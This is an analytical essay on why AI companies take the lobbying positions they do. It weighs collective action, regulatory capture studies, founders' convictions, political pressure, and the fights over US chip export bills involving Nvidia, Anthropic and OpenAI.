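Companies that want the same thing from legislators have a reason to lobby together, because a company that lobbies alone counts only its own gain. Suppose a proposed rule would cost each of five AI developers $100 million, and an extra $1 million of lobbying would cut the chance of its passing by half a percentage point. No developer would pay for that lobbying alone, since it is worth only $0.5 million to each, but all five would gain by splitting the cost, since it is worth $2.5 million to them together.

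Joint campaigns also save work, since five companies can share one legal analysis of a bill. A joint letter can hide that some of the companies would have accepted the rule with a few changes. One expert quoted in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to industry.

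A developer can stay out of the campaign against a rule, pay nothing and still benefit if the rule fails. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that this free-rider problem usually stops large groups from acting on a shared interest unless they can compel members to contribute or offer them something that outsiders cannot get. Small groups find it easier to act. If a $500 million cost fell on 500 developers, one company's refusal to pay would barely reduce the campaign's budget, and the others might never notice. If it fell on five, one refusal would take away a fifth of the budget, and the other four could threaten to stop paying too.

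One company may have enough at stake to fund the lobbying by itself. If a single developer bore half of the $500 million cost, the extra $1 million of lobbying would be worth $1.25 million to it, so it would pay regardless of what the others did. Olson therefore expected the largest members of a group to pay more than their share. Trade associations reduce free-riding by giving members private benefits, such as early news of bills, in return for dues that also fund lobbying.

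Frontier AI has few enough companies for Olson's argument to apply, but McCarty and Shahshahani's findings on concentrated industries suggest that small numbers do not guarantee cooperation. Olson's argument also covers only goals that companies share. Open and closed developers have little reason to campaign together on a liability rule that favours closed models, and a chipmaker that wants one export licence needs no partners. Companies are most likely to campaign together against rules that would burden every developer, or for changes that would relieve them all, such as federal preemption.

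### What capture means

Most critics of the industry's influence on AI law write about capture rather than coordination. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), citing work by Thomas Metcalf, gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than Stigler did. They count a policy outcome as capture when it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A licensing rule that shuts out start-ups could qualify, and so could a safety law that companies have weakened until it requires almost nothing. The first condition is hard to establish because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues asked gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, from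 preventing harm to promoting innovation.

Critics with very different politics accuse their opponents of regulatory capture. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation and blames that attack for a retreat from rules in the US and parts of the EU. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) attributes capture to capitalist interests in general and proposes an openly anti-capitalist AI policy.

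The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that worries about too much regulation, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The theory is named after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists who argued for the bans on moral grounds and the bootleggers who made money from them. In the institute's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. The original two groups never had to meet, so the theory describes regulatory capture without any agreement between those who benefit.

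### How experts describe the lobbying

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with experts from the EU or the UK, though the questions were about US policy. Wei asked about the goals of regulation and the companies involved, then showed the interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Two co-authors separately classified the answers and rarely disagreed.

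| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Trade on prestige and technical reputation | 7 |
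| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Send policymakers more material than they can assess | 1 |

Interviewees' examples of agenda-setting were warnings that regulation would make the US lose an "arms race" with China, and companies' efforts to make their own voluntary safety policies the starting point for law. Most feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One argued that legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The other said that developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, though that argument has weakened considerably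 since early 2024.

A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors would have to match them. This is the motive in Kennard's model. One policy analyst said that some companies could sincerely want public safety to be a priority, but other interviewees were more sceptical.

The interviews contain a little evidence of coordination. The congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks. Two European think-tank employees suggested larger corporations had more control over what their associations did. If so, a few large companies could present their own position as that of the whole industry. But most interviewees did not believe companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

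### How news reports describe it

Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for capture in news reports. They compiled a list of 27 mechanisms from earlier research and from weekly discussions among seven experts over ten months. The mechanisms fall into five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate
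- market influence, such as setting technical standards through a consortium
- evasion of the law, from self-serving interpretations to bribery
- influence over research and public debate

Two members of the team read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had built by sharing articles with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The team limited only the Reuters articles to these periods, although the University of Edinburgh, in *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, describes all 100 as coming from around those events.

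The team found 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common included efforts to influence research and debate, disregard for existing laws, and disputed interpretations of those laws. In 49 of the articles, the team also found a narrative that served to justify capture. The most frequent narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and narratives that put competitiveness ahead of oversight appeared in 12.

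Birhane and colleagues compare these methods to those of tobacco, oil and drug companies, and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They also describe "coordinated efforts" to make regulation look undesirable. Their examples include an open letter signed by hundreds of chief executives, which is good evidence of coordination because the signatories agreed to the same text. Another is a super PAC that they say Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, formed together. They appear to conflate Leading the Future with Meta's separate super PACs.

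### Safety as an argument against regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can also resist regulation by pointing to their own safety work. Yew and Judge build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how file-sharing companies designed software to avoid copyright law. They argue that safety techniques can go further and help change the law itself, by directing regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

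Yew and Judge's clearest example is safety evaluations, the tests developers run to check whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy promising extra safeguards if a model reaches certain capability levels, and these policies depend on reliable evaluations. Yet OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent", and Anthropic used the same idea in 2024 to argue against overly prescriptive legislation in California. Yew and Judge see the two positions as reinforcing each other. Evaluations seem rigorous enough to justify voluntary commitments but too immature for binding law, so more research becomes the priority, and the companies fund much of it.

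Yew and Judge make a similar argument about open release. Companies present open models as a source of innovation and then seek legal exemptions for them, as Google did in its 2021 response on the draft EU AI Act. The final Act exempted some open-source systems. Yew and Judge also fear that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems draws attention away from the human workers involved and makes it harder to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

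Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that the companies are insincere. A company's statement that evaluation science is immature can be true, sincere, and useful to the company. Yew and Judge also choose examples that illustrate their argument instead of sampling what companies say. A fuller sample would include Anthropic's support for the 2026 Illinois bill, which would turn the voluntary practice of publishing safety plans into a legal duty.

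### Lobbying alike and lobbying together

Under US competition law, similar behaviour by several companies does not by itself prove that they made an agreement. The Supreme Court held this in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), in which a cinema in suburban Baltimore sued film distributors that had all refused to let it show their newest films. Each distributor had its own reason to refuse, since city-centre cinemas drew larger audiences. Courts therefore look for further evidence, such as conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

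Companies that agree to lobby together are usually acting lawfully. In the *Noerr* case of 1961, railroads had hired a publicity firm to campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court ruled that US antitrust law does not forbid companies from joining forces to seek legislation, even when they want to damage a competitor. An agreement among AI developers to lobby together would therefore not be illegal in itself, so the question is whether such an agreement explains their stances.

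Two developers could make the same argument against a bill without having contacted each other. For example, a bill might require government approval before a model is released and make developers liable for what users do with it. A developer that publishes open-weight models may fear the liability because it cannot recall them, while one that sells access to a closed model may fear losing income while it waits for approval. Both may write to the legislature that the bill would harm innovation.

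An amendment could show whether the two developers are acting together or separately. If they are acting separately and the legislature drops the liability section, the first developer should object much less, while the second should object as much as before. If the first instead fights just as hard against the approval rule, which it had barely mentioned until then, an agreement to stand together becomes more plausible. Researchers would still need to rule out that the first developer had also begun to worry about delays.

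OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed that the science was nascent, which is consistent with parallel lobbying. Both sell closed models, both had published voluntary safety policies, and both would find it easier to keep revising those policies than to obey fixed rules. They therefore had similar reasons to make the claim, which was also a common view among researchers.

Whether companies acted together is a separate question from whether the outcome was captured, which depends on what happened to the law. Companies that have never spoken to one another could each press for the same exemption and together ruin a good bill. A well-organised joint campaign could fail, or could improve a badly written bill. A law that suits the industry may also have causes other than lobbying. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that many policymakers themselves believe that removing safety rules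 will help their country win an AI race. If they would have believed this without the companies' help, the result may be bad policy, but it is not capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

### What the studies can establish

Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees for their expertise and availability, partly through referrals, so the figure of 15 out of 17 interviews can't be generalized to all AI policy experts. The researchers also showed interviewees a list of channels, which probably prompted them to name some they would not have thought of. They deliberately contacted nobody who worked at a company developing general-purpose models. This protected the study from corporate spin but excluded the people most likely to know whether companies had planned their lobbying together. A congressional staffer, for example, might report that four lobbyists made the same argument in one week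 but not know whether they had met beforehand.

News coverage has different biases. Birhane and colleagues hand-collected 25 articles about regulation and capture, so it is unsurprising that every one contained a capture mechanism. Lobbying appeared in 40% of these articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The hand-collected articles served mainly to test the list of mechanisms, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary reporting. The Reuters sample is also selective, because the team drew it from periods of intense activity on AI policy and kept only articles with relevant titles. However, much lobbying happens in private and never reaches Reuters, so 3% is surely far below its importance.

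The classification also required a lot of judgement. Working separately, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms in another 44, and none of the same in the remaining 35. They settled their differences through discussion, which can correct oversights, but another team might not reach the same total of 249.

Some of the mechanisms do not require influence. Birhane and colleagues count a government repeating industry arguments as an instance of capture, though a minister may have reached the same view independently. They also count a company breaking copyright law, whether or not it tried to change any rule. They acknowledge that their results cannot establish whether any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome.

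*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests for one kind of capture using a more complete record, 2,664 substantial comments sent to US federal agencies in 40 AI-related consultations. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments should have contained more of it than other groups' comments. But government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. They also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove capture.

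Tran and colleagues did find a hint of cooperation. Trade associations cited roughly three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, and over twice as many government sources. They suggest that companies send informal comments and leave the legal argument to their associations. This would be a form of coordination, but associations may simply employ more lawyers.

The capture researchers could fairly reply that they did not need to prove the companies had an agreement. Neither part of Wei and colleagues' definition mentions one, and the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the news study, defines corporate capture as a process by which public bodies come to serve corporations instead of people. Whether the companies planned their lobbying together makes little difference to a citizen whom a weak law fails to protect.

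This reply is correct, but it means that evidence of capture cannot distinguish coordination from the structural explanation. If their economic positions lead all large developers to oppose a rule, and their separate lobbying defeats it against the public interest, then capture has occurred as the structural explanation would predict. The studies provide a good deal of information about how companies try to influence policy, but much less about why they choose the sides they do.

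### Signs of an agreement

The best place to start looking for evidence that companies act together is a company that lobbies against its own separate interest. Suppose a closed developer would gain from a law that makes open-weight models more expensive to release, but it campaigns against the law alongside open developers. It may be returning a favour, in which case we would expect the open developers to support it on an issue that matters less to them. Alternatively, its leaders may sincerely believe in open research, so their earlier statements need checking. The company may also have an interest that outsiders have missed, such as a plan to release open models itself.

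Pooled money is more direct evidence of coordination, since companies must agree to share a fund. The strength of that evidence depends on what the fund is for. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research, but contributing does not commit them to the same position on any bill. Ordinary trade association dues are similarly weak evidence, because members are also paying for conferences and information. A special contribution to a campaign against one bill would be strong evidence, particularly if the company had little to lose from the bill.

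Companies that draft together can leave traces in their documents. If two companies propose the same unusual amendment, or repeat the same mistake about a bill's section numbers, they probably worked from a shared text. Stock phrases such as "stifles innovation" are not evidence of this because everyone uses them. Researchers would also need to compare dates, since one company may have copied another's published letter. Tran and colleagues have already used software to find nearly identical comments, but they removed them as products of mass campaigns, which have little effect on final rules. A study of coordination would keep those comments and find out who sent them.

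## The case that beliefs and politics decide

A company may support a safety law because its leaders think AI is dangerous, or oppose one because they think the danger is imaginary. It may also change its position because an election has changed who holds power. Both explanations are harder to test than the structural one, because financial reports don't show whether a company's leaders mean what they say.

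### How founders keep control

Founders can act on their beliefs only if shareholders cannot stop them. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him unfit to run the company.

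A public benefit corporation gives directors more freedom. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, says it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty leaves directors wide discretion, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

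Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold just over half of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who must be approved by a committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. The structure therefore protects the founders' judgement from investors, but gives the public little protection if that judgement is poor or changes.

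OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, yet they backed opposing bills in Illinois. This legal form may let leaders act on their convictions, but it doesn't determine what they believe.

Employees' beliefs matter too, partly for economic reasons. Few people can do frontier research, and some of them worry about where it is heading. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A developer that fought every safety law might struggle to keep these researchers, so even a chief executive who doesn't fear AI could have a commercial reason to support some rules.

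### Adjusting to whoever holds power

Governments can reward or punish AI companies through contracts, export decisions and investigations, so a company that depends on their goodwill may support whatever the current administration wants. If so, companies with different businesses should shift in the same direction when the government changes. OpenAI's reversals may fit this pattern.

The arguments that persuade officials also vary. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who served in several US administrations, found that a moral argument for a rule can succeed under one administration and fail under another. In AI policy, views changed within a single administration. President Trump warned against "foolish rules" for AI in July 2025, but by May 2026 his officials were considering a formal review of new models before release, according to Alberto's *How Anthropic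 Courted Trump*. Trump objected to parts of the plan, and the White House made the review voluntary.

Alberto points to two political changes. David Sacks, who had opposed regulation as Trump's AI adviser, had left that job, and worry about AI had spread to voters of both parties. But he thinks the main cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. He describes Mythos as Anthropic's most persuasive lobbying tool. If he is right, its influence also hurt Anthropic, because export controls took the company's models offline in June.

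### What moves Anthropic

Anthropic is the hardest company to classify because its founders' stated beliefs and its commercial interests usually point in the same direction.

One argument that conviction shapes Anthropic's lobbying is that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked on AI safety before he had a company to protect. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda, in 2016, about five years before he and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens their personal financial motive but does not remove it, since a higher share price would still give them more money for causes they want to fund.

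Anthropic has also taken positions that hurt it politically. In February 2026, Amodei refused a Pentagon demand to remove safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. The Defense Secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and urging the industry to slow down. Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

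These conflicts did not obviously hurt sales. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. In July, Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* that the company stood alone in nearly every policy dispute and was still the world's most valuable start-up. Nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the dispute. The Pentagon case is good evidence that Amodei will risk government business over a principle. Because it concerned the terms of a contract, it is weaker evidence of which laws he would support if they threatened most of the company's revenue.

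Economic interest could also explain Anthropic's lobbying. Most of its revenue comes from businesses, and a bank that wants to put a model in charge of sensitive work has good reason to prefer a developer known for caution. Anthropic already publishes safety plans, so a law requiring them would add little to its work. Investors may also read warnings about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful.

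Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, while he was still Trump's adviser. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

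Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a statement quoted by Market Briefs, Amodei said the company wanted to make useful products, speak honestly about risks and benefits, and work with anyone serious about getting AI right. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a reasonable commercial argument, since most start-ups build products on someone else's model and Anthropic profits when they do well, but it doesn't cover the few start-ups that train competing models.

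Other critics make the accusation more specific. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big companies are the "father" of the rules and already have custody of them. PJ Media's *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice* (2026) adds a partisan motive, citing the former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff, and claims that the export restrictions Anthropic supports benefit the company and deter new competitors.

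Doescher's argument is strongest for rules that would keep competitors out, such as restrictions on open-weight models. A transparency law would do little to keep them out, because complying costs little compared with training a frontier model. An industry-wide slowdown could help Anthropic by reducing the pressure to keep spending on new models, but it could also hurt the company by giving weaker developers time to catch up, unless they had to slow down too.

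As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic says it will not slow down on its own and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A company that only wanted relief from competition would favour a slowdown that bound everyone, but so might one sincerely concerned about safety, if its leaders thought pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. When the shares began trading in November, Amodei went further, saying "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and promising not to bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not make these commitments conditional on what other developers do.

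The prospectus also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies selling shares commonly list long and varied risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, an expert told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The warning is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing.

Anthropic has also tried to repair its relations with the government. The Daily Beast reports that the company used a former Trump press aide as a consultant and registered an employee-funded political action committee that backs candidates of both parties. It also says Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending rose 511% under Trump's second term, but the baseline is early 2024, a year before he returned to office. It is clearer that Anthropic has adapted its methods to the party in power than that it has adapted its positions.

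### Andreessen Horowitz's convictions

Critics can question Anthropic's motives because its beliefs suit its business, and they can question opponents of regulation for the same reason. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that technology is the main source of human progress and that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Anyone who believed this would oppose most safety laws, whatever they invested in.

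The firm's investments give it the same reason to oppose regulation. It holds stakes in OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and many smaller companies. A venture fund loses money on most of its start-ups and makes its profit from a few huge successes, so a rule that slightly lowers the chance of a huge success can hurt the fund by more than the cost of compliance. Many of the firm's start-ups also save money by building on open-weight models.

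Andreessen and Horowitz describe their programme as a defence of "Little Tech" against big companies and bad government policy. If so, they should object much less to a rule that exempts small companies. Yet their firm fought California's 2024 safety bill, which mainly covered models that cost over $100 million to train. This looks like principled opposition to regulation, but the firm also had stakes in large developers, and the bill could have discouraged the release of open models that its start-ups used. Opposing a rule that burdened only its investments' competitors would be a clearer sign of conviction.

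### Whether only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier

Some critics think that leaders' beliefs hardly matter, because the cost of frontier AI forces every developer to behave in the same way. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer can stay at the frontier only by spending enormous sums on computing power.
2. Only investors and technology companies that want a financial return can supply those sums.
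3. They will abandon a developer that puts anything ahead of profit.
4. A developer that has to maximise profit will resist outside rules or bend them to its advantage.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That equals about 13 years of revenue at the company's July to September 2026 rate.

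Donors and investors worried about AI risk helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they could not pay bills this large. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC put in another $26 billion. These companies want a return, but their other interests may differ from Anthropic's. Nvidia opposes export controls that Anthropic supports, and Alphabet owns Google, a direct rival. If these investors used their leverage, they might push Anthropic towards policies that suit them rather than those that maximise its profit.

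Investors' leverage is harder to judge. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and nearly all the staff threatened to follow him. Altman was back within five days. This is the best evidence for the third premise, though the staff's threat may have mattered as much as Microsoft's offer.

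Anthropic's investors have fewer ways to intervene. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and the shares reserved mainly for strategic business partners carry no ordinary voting rights. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. So it could displease its backers for some time before running out of money, but it cannot pay for everything it has ordered unless revenue keeps growing or investors keep contributing.

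Investors bought the shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, although Anthropic had told them in the prospectus that it might not put profit first. They may not require it to maximise profit, or they may doubt that it will ever give up much of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) is sceptical of the company's stated purpose. It cites the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

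Even if investors could enforce profit-maximisation, the fourth premise would not follow. In Kennard's model, a profit-maximising company should support a strict rule when its rivals' costs are high enough. The claim that companies will either resist rules or turn them to their advantage covers almost every stance, so it predicts very little. Supporting a law also costs little compared with delaying a product. Anthropic's federal lobbying from July to September cost about one dollar for every $8,000 of revenue, and an investor who would be furious about a late release may not care about a letter supporting a modest transparency bill. Investor pressure should be much greater when a proposed rule would limit sales.

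### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle developed his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" after joining a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew it and that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules.

Yandle concluded that companies wanted such rules for protection from competition and new technology. Regulators wanted rules that were easy to enforce and unlikely to cause embarrassing mistakes, so they preferred simple requirements that applied to everyone. The ban on Sunday alcohol sales suited Baptists and bootleggers, and it also suited regulators because it was easy to administer. In Yandle's view, businesses gain most from regulation when the "solution" to a widespread public concern also moves money towards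 them.

Andreessen applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Like the R Street Institute, he cast safety advocates as the Baptists. His bootleggers were chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups. The theory applies just as well to deregulation. People who sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases can campaign alongside investors who would make money from looser rules. Andreessen may belong to both groups, and Amodei may likewise have both sincere and financial reasons to support regulation.

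Yandle's theory therefore explains how a law can attract enough support to pass, but not what any one supporter wants. The two groups' differences emerge when legislators work out details such as enforcement, because only the Baptists want the police to catch bootleggers. Similarly, a developer that supports a safety law out of conviction should accept strong enforcement against itself and have little objection to exempting small developers whose models pose no serious danger. A developer that wants to burden start-ups should oppose the exemption.

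Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* objects that Yandle's 1983 article leaves out voters. That is a slight overstatement, because he mentions that voters may discover that a rule costs them more than it is worth. But voters have no role in his central example, and their absence makes the theory less useful for AI now that the public is more worried about it. A company might support a law because it expects voters to demand something stricter if that law fails. Yandle ended his article by arguing that people and their ideas make a difference, citing officials such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who helped deregulate American airlines.

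### When beliefs shape the business

A founder's beliefs can influence both the company's business and its lobbying. Suppose two founders disagree about whether powerful models are dangerous. The worried one keeps models closed, tests them extensively and sells to cautious businesses. The other publishes model weights and attracts customers who want to modify them. Years later, the first company supports a strict liability law and the second opposes it. An analyst who compared their businesses would find that economic position predicted both stances, even though the founders' beliefs had caused both the economic positions and the stances.

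A company's economic position can also shape its employees' beliefs. People tend to adopt views that their work rewards, and those who disagree often leave. After ten years at an open-weight developer, a manager may sincerely believe that openness is safe because everyone around them has believed it and profited from it. An analyst could then infer little from the manager's sincerity about what the company would do if its business changed.

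Dates can help separate these possibilities. A belief that a founder published before the company existed, such as Amodei's concern in 2016, cannot be a product of that company's interests. Changes that affect only one possible cause are even more useful. If a company changes sides after a new chief executive with different views takes over the same business, that points to belief. A change of sides points to economic position if the founders stay but a new product changes how the company earns money.

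### When belief and profit diverge

The table shows what the purest form of each explanation predicts. It covers only binding rules, because companies give up little by supporting voluntary promises.

| Situation | Economic position | Conviction | Political circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders have long called a rule necessary, but it would hurt their company more than its rivals | Company opposes it | Company supports it | Company follows the government's view |
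| A rule would burden rivals, but the leaders have long called it useless | Company supports it | Company opposes it or stays out | Company follows the government's view |
| A different party takes power, with no change in the business or its leaders | Company keeps its preference but may say less | Company keeps its position, even at some cost | Company changes its position |
| New leaders with different views take over the same business | Company keeps its position | Company changes its position | Company keeps its position |

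If companies had agreed to act together, we would expect each to keep to the common position as long as the agreement held, even when that position hurt the company or contradicted its leaders' beliefs.

Licensing is an unusually clear test of whether economic position or belief drives Anthropic's lobbying. The structural explanation predicts that standalone developers will oppose licensing most strongly, but a leader who thinks that models are improving too fast to be safe should welcome the delay it would cause. Amodei's September essay points towards belief, although calling for regulation in general is far less risky for Anthropic than supporting a particular bill that could block its next model. Altman quickly embraced the essay, but three days later he argued that AI companies would pace their technology safely without needing regulation.

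## Chips, open models and the EU AI Act

Chip export controls are the simplest test of whether a company's place in the supply chain predicts its stance. Nvidia sells the restricted chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI buy computing power and compete with Chinese developers.

### The chip bills

For years, both American parties agreed on keeping the most advanced AI chips out of China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration broke with that consensus by allowing exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. Members of Congress from both parties wrote bills to limit such sales and tried to attach most of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

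The table shows where the bills stood in early December 2026. It draws mainly on The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) and Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries | The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the defence bill, but the final bill left it out |
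| SAFE Chips Act | Keep existing export limits in force for more than two years | Senators introduced it in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months | Cleared for the final defence bill on 3 December 2026, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad | Same |
| MATCH Act | Press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Same |
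| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control foreign companies' remote use of American chips | The House has passed it |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports both. Congress still has to pass the defence bill. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, which would now require toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing altogether.

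### How chip sellers lobbied

Nvidia led the campaign against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, with White House support. Infobae reported that the company's federal lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the bill's sponsor, Jim Banks, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat it. That figure is probably too high, since the $6 million Nvidia reported for 2025 covered its lobbying on every subject.

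In late September 2026, Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD asked the administration to get Congress to drop or change the new bills, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which cites Politico. This matches the prediction that chip sellers oppose export controls, though that was the easiest prediction to make.

The strength of Nvidia's opposition is harder to explain, because the GAIN AI Act might not have cost it much. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as a right of first refusal for American buyers. Nvidia could still have sought permission to export chips that American buyers had turned down, as long as it had not offered foreign customers a better price. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, argued that Nvidia had more willing buyers than chips, in which case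 it could have sold at home whatever it did not sell in China. Otherwise, American buyers would have declined the chips and the exports could have gone ahead.

The bill would still have added paperwork and delay, and Nvidia may have feared permanently losing Chinese customers to local chipmakers. Kennard's model covers a single period, so it leaves out the value of keeping a market for later.

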